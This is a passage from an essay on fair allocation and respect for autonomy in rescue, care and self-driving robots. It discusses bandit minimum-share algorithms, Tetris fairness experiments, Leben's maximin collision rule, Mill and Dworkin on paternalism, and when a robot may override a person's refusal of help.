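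Correcting one bias also leaves others. A route that Brandão and colleagues optimised for ethnicity remained skewed by age and gender. Planning this way requires knowing who lives where, which raises privacy problems, and many places that suffer disasters lack a census as detailed as England's. Brandão (2020), in a shorter paper also called *Fair navigation planning*, suggests that a planner without such data could still be fair to neighbourhoods.

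### A minimum share for everyone

A robot that serves the same people repeatedly may have to learn who makes the best use of its help, whereas the drone's planner had this kind of information before take-off. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (Claure, Chen and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical factory robot that brings engine parts to two workers, one fast and one slow.

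They treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and has to find the best one while playing. In a standard solution, the robot scores each worker by their average performance so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then hands the next part to whoever scores highest. The bonus is 2√(ln *T* / *n*), where *T* is the total number of turns and *n* is the number that this worker has had. It is larger for workers the robot has less evidence about, so a worker who starts badly still gets more chances. Over a long run, however, the slower worker gets almost none of the parts.

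Claure and colleagues prevent this by guaranteeing everyone a minimum share. With two workers and a 25% minimum, the strict version of their algorithm divides time into blocks of four turns. One worker always gets the first turn, the other always gets the third, and the scores decide the second and fourth. In a looser version, each turn has a 50% chance of going to the worker with the higher score and is otherwise assigned at random. In both versions, the better worker gets about 75% of the turns once the robot has learned who that is.

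Suppose the fast worker succeeds with 80% of the parts and the slow one with 40%. Out of 100 parts, a robot that always chose the fast worker would produce 80 successes. With a 25% minimum, it would produce 70 (60 from the fast worker and 10 from the slow one), and with equal turns, it would produce 60. Each percentage point added to the minimum reduces the total by 0.4 successes.

Claure and colleagues prove that their algorithm loses little by having to learn, about as little as the standard one. But they measure this loss against an ideal robot that already obeys the minimum share. Their guarantee therefore shows that the robot learns efficiently under the 25% rule, but it doesn't count the ten successes lost to the rule itself.

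Guaranteeing each person a minimum share of turns can leave overall performance unchanged if people are good at different things. Chen, Modi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*, give the example of making pins, where one worker may be better at cutting the wire and another at measuring it. If both tasks come up equally often, a robot that always picks the better worker already gives each of them half the turns, so a minimum below half changes nothing. If one worker is better only at a task that comes up 10% of the time, a minimum above 10% reduces overall performance. Their simulations matched both predictions.

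The robot favours the fast worker because doing so is useful, not because skill entitles that worker to more. The minimum share is the only part of the rule that could express what the robot owes the slow worker, and the mathematics doesn't determine whether that share should be 10% or 40%.

The rule also needs many turns to work as intended. In a single rescue, the looser version becomes a weighted lottery. A 25% minimum at the river would give Sarah one chance in four of being chosen and lower the expected number of survivors from 0.45 to about 0.37. Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023) point out in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making* that fair bandit algorithms treat each choice as leaving the next one unchanged. That assumption fails in longer rescues, because a robot that drives to one casualty changes which others it can reach in time.

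### How people judge unequal shares

Claure and colleagues tested their minimum shares on pairs of people playing Tetris online. Thirty times per game, the algorithm chose which partner would control the next seven blocks. The analysis covered 282 people, with minimum shares of 25%, 33% or 50%. The researchers left out a version with no minimum because it had divided turns much as the 25% version did in pilot games. That is unsurprising in so short a game, because with success rates of 0.8 and 0.4, the uncertainty bonus alone would give the weaker player about a third of the 30 turns.

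The weaker player in each pair trusted the system more with a 33% minimum than with 25% (p = 0.037). Their trust was also higher with equal turns than with 25%, but not significantly (p = 0.061). Fairness ratings did not differ significantly between the three minimums. Under the 25% minimum, though, weaker players rated the system's fairness to themselves lower than stronger players did (3.97 against 4.82 out of 7). One participant said that the better player got more turns, "Which makes sense but was why it felt unfair."

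This is modest evidence that a minimum share builds trust, since trust was measured with a single survey question and only one of the comparisons was significant. Teams did not score significantly worse with fairer shares, and the median score rose. Weaker players seemed to do worse per turn when they had fewer turns, perhaps because they stopped trying. If so, the slow worker's 0.4 in the factory example is not fixed, and a robot that gives someone few turns may partly cause the poor performance it then measures.

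In *The social consequences of Machine Allocation Behavior*, Claure, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a much larger inequality. They recruited 232 people for a similar game, Co-Tetris, and put them in pairs. In some pairs, the players had equal turns. In the others, one randomly chosen player got 90% of the blocks and the partner got 10%. An algorithm always allocated the turns, but the experimenters told some participants that another person was doing it and told the rest that an AI was. The table gives the average ratings.

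| Share of turns | Fairness of the shares (1–5) | Fairness of the procedure (1–5) | Closeness to partner (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.73 |
| 50% | 3.66 | 3.41 | 3.57 |
| 90% | 3.84 | 3.47 | 3.47 |

People with 90% of the turns rated the arrangement about as fair as people with half of them did, which is a reason not to rely on satisfied recipients to judge whether a robot is fair. Those with 10% also felt more distant from their partners, even though their partners had done nothing but receive blocks. Whether participants believed the allocator was human or AI made no detectable difference to their fairness ratings. It did seem to affect how dominant the favoured players found their partners, but the paper is inconsistent about the direction.

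Teams with unequal turns scored 896 on average, against 548 for teams with equal turns. Fleischman (2023), in *Tetris reveals how people respond to an unfair AI algorithm*, quotes Claure's explanation that a team does better if a strong player gets most of the blocks, and that anyone who gets 90% of them will improve. Giving strong players more blocks cannot explain much of the gap, because the experiment favoured weak players as often as strong ones, so practice is a more plausible explanation. The gap is also uncertain. Among teams that believed an AI was in charge, the paper's regression estimate of the gap is 194 points with a standard error of 175, which is compatible with no difference.

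Both Tetris studies asked for opinions only after the game. *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024) examined how opinions change during a game. In a laboratory, 40 people played the shooting game Space Invaders against a robot called Shutter, while a second robot, Nao, helped one side or the other. In the first two-minute round, Nao switched sides after every ten enemies it shot. In each of the next two rounds, it helped only one player for one minute, early in one round and late in the other, and helped both equally for the remaining minute. Participants then watched a recording and rated Nao's fairness up to the 5th, 60th and 119th second.

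When the one-sided minute came first, the average rating fell from 2.9 to 1.9 out of 5, then rose slightly to 2.2. When it came second, the rating rose from 2.8 to 3.3, then fell to 1.8. Participants gave the two unequal rounds almost the same overall rating (1.60 and 1.63), against 3.48 for the equal round, although Claure and colleagues had expected late unfairness to lower the overall rating more because people remember recent events better. Across all three rounds, people whom Nao had favoured rated it only a little fairer than people it had neglected did (2.45 against 1.96), and the difference was not statistically significant.

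These results favour the strict version of the minimum share over the random one. The strict version keeps everyone close to their minimum throughout, while the random version does so only on average and could ignore somebody for a long stretch. But the experiment didn't test whether a robot can make up for neglecting someone, because after its one-sided minute Nao went back to equal help and never favoured the neglected player. People might judge a robot more favourably if it brought water to the north of a town on Monday and gave the south extra on Tuesday.

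### Maximin in a collision

Minimum shares protect people who would otherwise get little, but they still let the robot use whatever is left to seek the best overall outcome. Derek Leben's *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017) proposes a collision algorithm that always puts the worst-off person first. The car estimates each person's chance of survival under each available action, then applies maximin, which selects the action with the highest minimum chance of survival.

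Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gives the example of four pedestrians who stumble into the road in front of a car with one passenger. The car can brake, but will still hit them, or it can swerve into a wall.

| Action | Passenger's chance of survival | Each pedestrian's chance of survival | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and hit the pedestrians | 99% | 5% | 1.19 |
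| Swerve into the wall | 1% | 99% | 3.97 |

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Find the lowest chance of survival under each action (5% if the car brakes, 1% if it swerves).
2. Choose the action whose lowest chance is higher.
3. If there is a tie, set the tied values aside and compare the next lowest. If no difference remains, choose at random.

So the car hits the pedestrians. This raises the lowest chance of survival from 1% to 5% but adds 2.78 expected deaths, and the car would do the same if forty people were in the road. If the 1% and 5% were swapped, it would swerve. A car's estimates are unlikely to be accurate to four percentage points, so a small error could determine who dies.

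Leben considers the worry that the rule rewards carelessness. Suppose that wearing a seat belt raised the passenger's chance of surviving the wall from 1% to 6%. The pedestrians would then have the lowest chance, so the car would swerve, and the passenger's chance would fall from 99% to 6% because she had buckled up. Philosophical Disquisitions reports the sensible answer that such dilemmas are rare and seat belts help in every other crash. Passengers therefore have no incentive to leave their belts off, but it is still odd that the rule would penalize this passenger for wearing hers.

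The justification for the algorithm is the bigger problem. Leben follows Rawls in asking what self-interested people would agree to if they did not know who they would turn out to be and, like Rawls, assumes they would choose maximin. Keeling (2017) rejects this assumption in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*. He appeals to a standard axiom of rational choice, under which a small enough risk of the worst outcome is worth taking for a good enough chance of the best. People accept such risks whenever they cross a road to buy lunch, but maximin forbids them. Keeling also doubts that a probability of survival is one of the basic goods that Rawls's theory distributes, even if survival itself is.

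The example's figures support Keeling. Somebody with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of survival if the car brakes and 79% if it swerves. It would be strange for a self-interested person to choose braking. A defender could reply that Rawls doesn't let people know even that each position is equally likely. But the car has already counted the people and estimated their chances, and I see no good reason for the people choosing its rule to ignore that information. Leben also points out, correctly, that every moral rule has some counter-intuitive results if followed consistently, but that gives no reason to prefer this rule.

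Leben's book *Ethics for Robots* extends the approach to search and rescue drones, where the third step would decide most cases because the options often tie at zero, as they did at the river. For example, a drone might have to choose between saving one person with a 90% chance of success and saving five others with an 80% chance each. Competent programmers could read "set the tied values aside" in two ways that lead to opposite choices. If they delete every zero, the program compares 90% with 80% and sends the drone to the one. If they delete one zero from each option at a time, as leximin requires, the next lowest values are 0% and 80%, and the drone goes to the five.

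Maximin is easier to accept as one consideration among several. IoT World Today's *Ethical Algorithm Developed for Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a later driving planner from the Technical University of Munich that uses five principles, including reducing risk and giving priority to those who might be worst affected.

### Refusals and requests

None of these rules accounts for what a recipient decides. Brandão and colleagues list human autonomy among their requirements, but they mean the operator's control over the balance between fairness and efficiency. A person who waves the drone away still counts as found. The bandit algorithm records how well each worker performs, and it would keep bringing parts to a worker who wanted to give a turn to a colleague. *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions* (Claure, 2024) lists robots that adapt to people's feedback in real time as future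 work.

Other allocation algorithms divide goods or chores according to preferences people enter. Lee and Baykal (2017) studied such programs in *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*. About a third of participants thought the results less than fair (30% when judging for themselves and 36% for the group), often because the programs did not account for social behaviour or because people found it hard to put their preferences into numbers.

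A preference also differs from a refusal, because a program can let somebody else's stronger preference outweigh it, whereas a competent person's refusal of help is supposed to settle whether the robot helps them. Designers could fit some such decisions into the existing formulas. Claure and colleagues note that each worker could have a different minimum share, so a robot could set the minimum to zero for somebody who gives theirs up. A request for more is harder to accommodate, because the minimums cannot add up to more than 100% and any increase limits what is left for the others.

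The collision algorithm has no such setting. Even if the passenger shouts at the car to swerve into the wall, it protects her and hits the four pedestrians, because her chance of surviving the wall is still the lowest in the table.

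## What respect for a person's choice requires

A passenger who shouts at her car to swerve into a wall, so that it misses four pedestrians, is accepting almost certain death. Whether the car should obey depends partly on what kind of choice she has made. A choice deserves respect if it meets four conditions:

- She is competent to make this particular decision now.
- She is informed about the facts that matter to it, including what will probably happen if she gets her way.
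- Nobody is forcing, threatening or deceiving her. A flood leaves people with bad options, but it doesn't coerce them. A robot that gave drinking water only to people who agreed to evacuate probably would.
- The matter is hers to decide.

The passenger has perhaps a second to think, so it is doubtful that she is competent to choose. Her competence would be easier to establish if she had chosen the car's behaviour before setting off. *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice* (Bracanović, 2024) discusses letting passengers choose such settings, and the worry that most would protect themselves and more pedestrians would die. A passenger who sets the car to sacrifice her is mainly risking her own life, but if she sets it to protect her no matter who else is harmed, she is also making a decision for the pedestrians that she has no right to make.

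### Mill, Feinberg and Dworkin

The fourth condition owes most to John Stuart Mill. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others, which philosophers call the harm principle. Others may argue or plead with a person for his own good, but never force him: "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." Mill limited the principle to people with mature faculties, which excluded children. He also excluded whole societies that he considered backward, which shows how easily people in power can misuse a test of competence.

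Mill's example of a permissible rescue is stopping a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". But if harm is possible and not certain, only he can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others may then warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

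A robot forecasts in probabilities, so it would almost never be certain in Mill's sense. Even the unsafe bridge in his example might have held for one more crossing. Seizing the man seems justified mostly because he doesn't know about the danger.

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg's view, soft paternalism, centres on whether a person's choice is voluntary. In a passage that *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes, he concludes that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or when it must intervene briefly to find out whether it is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* applies this view to a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If he speaks only Japanese and nobody can warn him, a soft paternalist would hold him back to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he does know and still wants to cross,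 even to kill himself, the soft paternalist must let him. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

Feinberg held that once a person's choice is voluntary enough, others may not override it, however great the harm or gentle the coercion. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) quotes him calling sovereignty "an all or nothing concept". His view therefore depends on how voluntary a choice must be, which is hard to judge in an emergency such as a flooding stairwell.

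Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* finds two arguments in Mill. One is that adults know their own interests best, so interference usually goes wrong. This supports only a presumption against interfering, which good sensors weaken. A robot linked to a river gauge may predict better than a householder when the water will arrive, but not how much he would mind leaving his house. Mill's other argument is that making one's own choices, however unwise, is part of being a person, and better forecasts don't weaken this argument.

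Dworkin still accepted some paternalism, because he thought fully rational people would agree to it in advance as a kind of insurance. It would cover dangerous and irreversible decisions, decisions made under extreme pressure, and dangers that people don't properly appreciate. Nearly every refusal of rescue in a disaster fits one of these descriptions. But he also put a heavy burden of proof on the authorities and required them to use the least restrictive alternative, even at great expense or inconvenience. He was writing about legislation. In a rescue, the least restrictive alternative may be twenty minutes of patient conversation, which delays help for whoever is waiting next.

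### Four people in danger

A panicking woman may cling to a balcony rail and scream at the robot to get away. Fear alone doesn't make her incompetent, and fearing a machine with steel arms is reasonable. Her competence depends on whether she can understand what the robot tells her and say what will happen if it leaves. If she can't, Mill's exception for people too agitated to reflect applies.

Dworkin suggested an enforced waiting period for people in temporary states such as great fear, but there may be no time for one when a river is rising. He conceded that if no such arrangement were practical, perhaps there should be no restriction at all. He was discussing suicide, though, and a panicking person usually wants to live. Pulling her off the balcony would therefore probably serve her own aim, as seizing the man on the bridge served his.

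An unconscious man has no current decision to respect. A robot that carries him out acts without his consent but not against his will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also draws this distinction. The robot may presume that he wants rescue, as doctors do with unconscious patients, but it may not presume that he would give up his place to somebody else.

The person who underestimates a flood is a harder case. Suppose a man says the water never gets past his front step, but the gauge upstream indicates that it will reach his ceiling. If he hasn't heard about the gauge, the robot should tell him. If he has heard and doesn't believe it, he might still seem uninformed, but if the robot treated all disbelief that way, nobody could validly disagree with it. Some beliefs, though, are too wild to defer to. Dworkin borrows Robert Nozick's example of a man who thinks he will float upwards if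 he jumps out of a window. Most people would hold him back, even if he had been told about gravity many times.

One approach is to separate mistakes about facts from mistakes about values. Weak paternalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term, permits interference only with mistakes about facts. Ben-Moshe, in *Internal and External Paternalism*, similarly asks whether a person's judgement is mistaken by a standard internal to their point of view. The robot could therefore ask the man what he would want if the gauge were right. If he says "then get me out", his mistake about the water is defeating his own aims, but if he says he would stay with his dog, the mistake makes no difference to his choice. Even after the first answer, if the flood were a risk rather than a certainty, Mill would let the robot only warn him.

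An advance refusal of treatment is a decision made before the emergency it applies to. Dworkin discusses a Christian Scientist who refuses a blood transfusion because avoiding "impure substances" may matter more to him than staying alive. Suppose a robot finds an unconscious woman carrying a signed refusal of this kind. She resembles Odysseus, another of Dworkin's examples, because both decided in advance for a time when they would be unable to decide well. Odysseus told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore any later order to release him.

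But Odysseus knew what he was about to face. Dworkin quotes a passage in which Mill put less trust in irrevocable decisions about a distant future that people had not yet experienced. That is a reason to read the woman's document narrowly. Her refusal of blood doesn't cover being taken out of the water, so the robot should carry her out and tell the medics that she has refused a transfusion. If she wakes, is competent and asks for blood, her new decision replaces the old one because, unlike Odysseus, she never asked anyone to ignore a later change of mind.

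### Being left alone and being helped

Even when people are competent, informed and uncoerced, "leave me alone" and "I want the robot's help now" do not deserve the same protection. The argument for treating them differently has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A competent, informed and uncoerced person has authority over what others do to her body.
2. A robot can respect her refusal by not touching her. It can do this for any number of people at once, usually at little cost to anyone else.
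3. Help uses up time, battery charge and stretcher space. When these are scarce, giving them to one person means that another goes without.
4. A demand for scarce help is therefore partly a decision about what other people receive, and no single recipient has authority over that.
5. So a valid refusal normally settles whether the robot treats her, but a valid demand does not settle whom it helps. The robot must weigh her claim against other people's.

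The second premise needs the word "usually" because of people like the man in the narrow passage, whose refusal keeps the robot from reaching the woman behind him. The conclusion also allows for strong claims to help. A woman with a crushed leg may have an overwhelming claim to the robot's help, but it comes from her need and would be just as strong if she didn't ask. From her request, the robot mainly learns that she consents, and perhaps something about her condition.

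Mill took a similar view of competition. Whoever wins a place in a crowded profession benefits from other people's disappointment, but he thought the losers had no right to be spared it unless the winner used fraud, treachery or force. He accepted their disappointment because competition serves the general interest. That argument gives little support for rescuing whoever calls loudest, so a rescue robot still needs a fair rule for choosing between people.

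The distinction may seem meaningless to someone the robot leaves behind. If she was planning to attend her daughter's wedding, the robot ends that plan whether it abandons her or drops a slab on her. Mill accepted that people can do evil through inaction, and that society may sometimes compel a person to save a life. But he thought that holding people answerable for failing to prevent harm should be the exception.

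The objection that withholding help violates autonomy is partly right. Abandoning someone can be a terrible wrong, and a fire service could hardly defend its robot by pointing out that it never touched the person. But if withholding help always violated autonomy, a robot with one stretcher and two casualties would violate someone's autonomy whatever it did, because it can avoid interfering with both people but can carry only one. Both have plans, so the choice between them has to rest on something else, such as their needs or prospects.

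The objection is stronger when the robot has taken away help that she would otherwise have had. She may have sent her neighbour away because the robot promised to return, or the robot may have broken down on the stairs, where it is blocking other rescuers. It has then left her worse off than if it had never come, which is much closer to interference.

### Hooker and Kim's logical test

Hooker and Kim (2018), in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, make non-interference a logical test for a machine's rules. They object to Anderson and Anderson's method of scoring autonomy alongside benefits. Under that method, if violating one person's autonomy would bring one unit of benefit to each of 10,000 people, the violation must score −10,001 for the machine to reject it. With one beneficiary, −2 would be enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the value of a person's autonomy should depend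 on how many others would gain from violating it. They instead treat respect for autonomy as a constraint that ordinary gains cannot outweigh.

Their test applies to *action plans*, which have the form "if these reasons apply, do this", or C ⇒ A. For example, a woman plans to cross the road to her bus stop if no cars are coming. A man who drags her back from an empty road interferes with her plan. He does not interfere with it if he drags her out of the path of a car she hasn't noticed, because she planned to cross only if no cars were coming. Mill reasons in much the same way about the bridge.

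The joint autonomy principle extends the idea to groups. Suppose agent *a* has the plan C(a) ⇒ A(a), and other agents a₁, a₂ and so on have plans Cᵢ(aᵢ) ⇒ Aᵢ(aᵢ). Agent *a* violates their joint autonomy if:

□P(C(a) ∧ ⋀ᵢCᵢ(aᵢ)) ∧ □(A(a) ↪ ¬⋀ᵢAᵢ(aᵢ))

Here □ means that *a* would be irrational to deny what follows, P means "it is physically possible that", ∧ and ⋀ mean "and", ¬ means "not", and ↪ marks interference. In words, *a* cannot rationally deny either that everyone's reasons could apply at once or that *a*'s action would stop the others from all carrying out their plans. The group version covers someone who throws a bomb into a crowd without knowing whom it will hit. In *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, Hooker (2018) adds that the principle protects only ethical plans, so grabbing a mugger's arm does not violate his autonomy.

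Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, apply a simpler version to driving. They count two plans as consistent if:

◇P(A₁ ∧ A₂) ∨ ¬□P(C₁ ∧ C₂)

This means the agent can rationally believe either that both actions are possible together or that the reasons for them cannot both apply (◇ means "can rationally believe" and ∨ means "or"). In the paper's example, a pedestrian dashes in front of a car with another car close behind. Braking might cause a crash but might not, so it is consistent with the plans of the driver behind. Failing to brake is certain to kill or seriously injure the pedestrian, which is inconsistent with her plans. The driver in front must therefore brake.

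The answer is sensible, but the test depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Braking would still pass if it had a 95% chance of killing the driver behind. If the pedestrian had one chance in a thousand of leaping clear, failing to brake would pass too, so the principle would no longer favour either action. Many of a rescue robot's choices involve chances between 0 and 100%, where the test gives little guidance.

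### When two plans cannot both succeed

Suppose a man and a woman each plan to leave on a robot's only stretcher. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson explain in *Taking Principles Seriously* that the joint principle protects a set of plans only if those plans are consistent with each other. These two plans conflict, so the robot does not violate the pair's joint autonomy by disappointing one of them. But taking either person still interferes with the other's plan considered alone. On a literal reading, the robot is not allowed to take either person or to leave both behind.

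Requiring the plans to be ethical doesn't help. A plan is unethical if it interferes with an ethical one. If the man's plan is ethical, then the woman's is not, but we could equally assume that hers is ethical and conclude that his is not.

McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, raises a similar problem. Two guests at a party want the last slice of brie, and one reaches the table first and takes it. He has defeated the other guest's plan without doing anything wrong, so McDonald thinks the principle, which would forbid this, is too restrictive.

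Hooker and Kim could reply that the plans have further conditions. The slower guest presumably meant to eat the brie if there was any left, and the woman may plan to leave on the stretcher if the robot brings it to her. If the robot goes to the man, her condition is not met, so the robot has not interfered with her plan. Hooker and Kim also hold that a preference is not an action plan. A patient who refuses her medicine may not want a machine to tell the supervisor, but doing so does not in itself stop her from doing anything she planned. Similarly, if the woman says "I want the robot to come to me", she is expressing a preference about what the robot does rather than a plan for what she will do.

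Both replies preserve the difference between refusing help and demanding it, but neither determines whom the robot should take. Kim and colleagues use a separate principle for that, which requires the agent to choose whichever permissible action produces the most total utility. They acknowledge in a footnote that maximin, or a mixture of utility and equity, might be more rational. So although fairness is most of the problem when two people need one stretcher, their system includes it only as an optional replacement for utility.

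### Acting without knowing people's plans

The principle forbids interference only when the agent would be irrational to deny that it is interfering. A robot that knows little about people's plans can therefore do more without violating the principle, and a robot that never asks about them would be the least restricted.

Almost everyone has plans that death or serious injury would ruin, so a robot doesn't need to know who people are to conclude that the principle forbids running them over. Refusals are harder to interpret because they often have unstated conditions. A man who says "I'm staying" may mean that he will stay whatever happens, or only while the stairs are dry. If the robot carries him out once the stairs have flooded, it interferes with the first plan but not the second.

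Hooker and Kim leave the test to human programmers, but a programmer working months before the flood knows even less about this man than the robot does. McDonald doubted that AI systems could judge which beliefs are rational or understand people's reasons for acting. That doubt is less persuasive now that language models can discuss such reasons quite competently. The robot's bigger problem is lack of evidence, since a frightened man may say only a sentence or two. The robot should use that brief exchange to ask whether he would still want to stay if the water reached the stairs.

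## When a robot may override a person's decision

Suppose a man in a flooding house has told a robot he will stay even if the water reaches the stairs. The robot is strong enough to carry him out anyway, and its designers could defend doing so on four grounds: his staying harms other people, he is not competent to decide, he is mistaken about the danger, or the harm to him would be so grave that it outweighs his choice. Several of these may apply at once in an emergency, but they call for different responses. If he is only mistaken, for example, the robot should explain the danger to him instead of carrying him out.

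### Harm to other people

A robot that moves a man blocking a narrow passage does so for the sake of the woman behind him, so it hardly matters whether he is competent or well informed. The same reasoning applies to a car that takes control from a driver heading for a crowd.

But almost every decision harms somebody else in some way. If the man in the flooding house drowns, his daughter will grieve and a fire crew may have to search for his body. If losses like these justified overriding a person's decision, nobody could ever refuse rescue. A narrower version of the ground counts a harm only if the other person has a claim to be spared it and the robot can't prevent it in some other way. The daughter's grief doesn't entitle her to have her father removed from his own house, and the fire service can protect its crew by waiting until the water falls. In the passage, however, there is no other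 way round, and the woman may die if the robot stays where it is.

The robot must also consider how moving the man would harm him. If he has a bruised hip, dragging him aside would cause him pain and indignity, which seem minor compared with saving her life. If his spine is broken and moving him might paralyse him, the robot would be injuring one person to benefit another. That would be hard to justify even if he were unconscious and had not refused to be moved.

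### Doubtful competence

If the man in the house is delirious from cold and can't say what will happen when the robot leaves, respect for autonomy doesn't protect his "no". Even soft paternalists accept this reason for overriding people for their own good, which makes it the least controversial one. It is hard to apply, because a robot at a window may hear only a few slurred words, and slurring can come from hypothermia, drink, missing dentures or an old stroke that left the man's understanding intact.

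*Assistive robots for the social management of health* (2020) points out that illness can impair judgement, so patients cannot always keep authority over the robots that care for them. But a patient's ability to make a particular decision should be checked directly rather than inferred from a diagnosis. Someone with early dementia may be unable to manage her money but still know that she doesn't want a bath.

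Assessing whether a person is competent to refuse rescue can also become circular. Responders check a patient's mental state when he refuses to get on the stretcher, but rarely when he gets on without a word. If the refusal itself then counts as a sign of confusion, he can pass the check only by agreeing with the robot. A fairer test would use questions that a person can answer correctly while still refusing, such as how high the water is and how its level will change.

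Once a person has clearly been found incompetent, her refusal no longer settles what the robot should do, but her fear and what she wanted when she was well still count. If a confused woman screams when a robot tries to wash her, the robot could fetch someone she knows or try again later.

### Mistaken beliefs

When a person is acting on a mistake about the facts, a robot is justified in stopping them mainly until someone has told them the truth. Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, describes a small humanoid robot that follows roughly this rule. The robot simulates the consequences of its possible next actions, and Winfield based its rules on Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Other robots played the humans. When one of them walked towards a danger zone, the first robot left its own route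 to block the way. The other robot stopped to avoid a collision, and the first robot then resumed its route.

In some versions, the rescuer first called out "danger!" If the walker replied "ok, understood", the rescuer changed its description of the walker from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and let it carry on.

This is close to Mill's treatment of the man at the unsafe bridge, but the reply is weak evidence of understanding. A person might say it just to get rid of the robot, and a six-year-old could say it too. The robot also assumes that the walker has not understood until it hears the right words, so a deaf person would find it blocking the path without explanation. Asking people to say what the danger is would take a few seconds longer but reveal much more. The experiment used robots with a programmed reply in place of humans, so it shows that the rule is easy to build but not that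 it suits people.

A warning could also help a robot that has two people to protect. In Winfield's other trials, two walkers headed for danger at the same time and the rescuer had no rule for choosing between them. In three trials out of five it set off towards one and then turned towards the other, partly because it recalculated about once a second. If one walker had heard a warning and answered that it understood, the rescuer could have gone straight to the other.

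The robot may be the one that is mistaken. During the 2001 attack on the World Trade Center, announcements told people who were leaving to return to their desks (Wagner, 2021, *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*). Anyone who ignored them was wise to do so. A person who doesn't believe a robot's warning may therefore have good reasons, and the robot should find out why before treating the disbelief as an error.

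### Grave harm to the person alone

Suppose the man in the house is competent, believes the forecast and wants to stay because he has lived there for fifty years. If nobody else is at risk, only hard paternalism would justify carrying him out. The best argument for it is that death would end all his future choices, so using force for ten minutes could let him make his own decisions for years afterward.

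Under that argument, the robot would maximise the amount of autonomy a person has instead of respecting it. By the same reasoning, a household robot could confiscate its owner's cigarettes or lock up his motorcycle. The rescued man might be grateful later, or he might spend those years resenting a machine that decided where he would live.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023), an analysis of how AI assistance can go wrong, raises a stronger objection: paternalism is unjustified when people act on well-informed and considered values. Its conditions exempt only choices too minor to affect people's real freedoms or their idea of a good life. On this view, the importance of a decision is a reason to leave it to the person. Whether a man leaves his home of fifty years is more clearly his own business than whether he wears a coat, and a robot that forced a coat on him would do less damage.

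People who work in care seem torn about when a robot may override a person's decision. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, Zhong and Schmiedel (2025) studied plans for a robot that would remind nursing-home residents about therapy and walk them there. They drew on interviews and two focus groups with 23 participants: five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders. All the groups agreed that if a resident refused to go, her autonomy should take priority over care, but everyone except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate her first. One relative said the robot "should motivate but not decide".

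The caregivers were stricter about residents who wanted to walk back alone. One said safety comes first in this case, because some residents cannot assess the danger and might have an accident where staff couldn't find them. This argument is partly about competence, so it supports hard paternalism less than it seems to. It would justify accompanying only the residents who can't judge the risk.

Zhong and Schmiedel recommend looking for ways to keep residents safe without taking away their independence. They also report that Heather Draper and Tom Sorell tested an ethical framework for home robots on older people and carers, who put autonomy first except when safety was at risk. This exception is too broad to programme as it stands, because almost anything an 85-year-old does carries some risk of a fall.

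### The mildest step that works

Between leaving people alone and dragging them out, a robot has several options. The table puts them in rough order of strength.

| Step | A man who won't leave a flooding house | A patient who refuses a pill |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Reports the reading from the river gauge | Says what the pill is for |
| Warn | Says when the water will reach the ceiling | Describes what could happen without it |
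| Persuade | Offers to bring his dog | Suggests taking it with food |
| Decline to help | Won't carry his supplies up to the attic | Won't throw the pill away for her |
| Alert a human | Calls the fire crew | Messages her nurse |
| Take control | Steers his powered wheelchair outside | Gives the drug through her infusion pump |
| Restrain | Holds him and carries him out | Holds her down and gives the drug |

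A robot is usually required to take the mildest step that will work in the time available. If floodwater will arrive in five minutes, it can't spend ten persuading someone to leave. Which step is mildest also depends on the person. Messaging a nurse is harmless to most patients, but it could be a serious breach of trust for one who has asked the robot to keep her illness private.

The requirement is dangerous if "works" means that the person gives in. A competent man who has made up his mind will not yield to information, warnings or persuasion, so the robot would try every measure in the table and finish by restraining him. The reason for intervening must determine what counts as working. If the robot suspects that he is mistaken about the danger, informing him has worked once he understands it, even if he still refuses. If he is blocking a passage, only moving him will work, but moving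 him 30 centimetres may be enough, without taking him out of the building.

Sometimes a better design makes it unnecessary to override a person's decision. Zhong and Schmiedel describe a disagreement over a robot that would film older people in the bathroom in case they fell. Medical staff wanted it to stop as soon as the person asked, while caregivers thought watching was part of their job. The researchers then developed software that analyses joint movements without storing the video. Someone who wants no camera at all could still object, but the software greatly reduces her loss of privacy.

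Whether it is gentle for a robot to decline to help depends on what the person can do without it, even though doing nothing looks gentle. In a 2015 poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, 325 people considered Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who is too frail to fetch things for herself. Her doctor has advised her to stop drinking, and she tells her care robot to bring her a drink. A second case concerned Jack, a severely obese 42-year-old man who wants junk food after a stroke.

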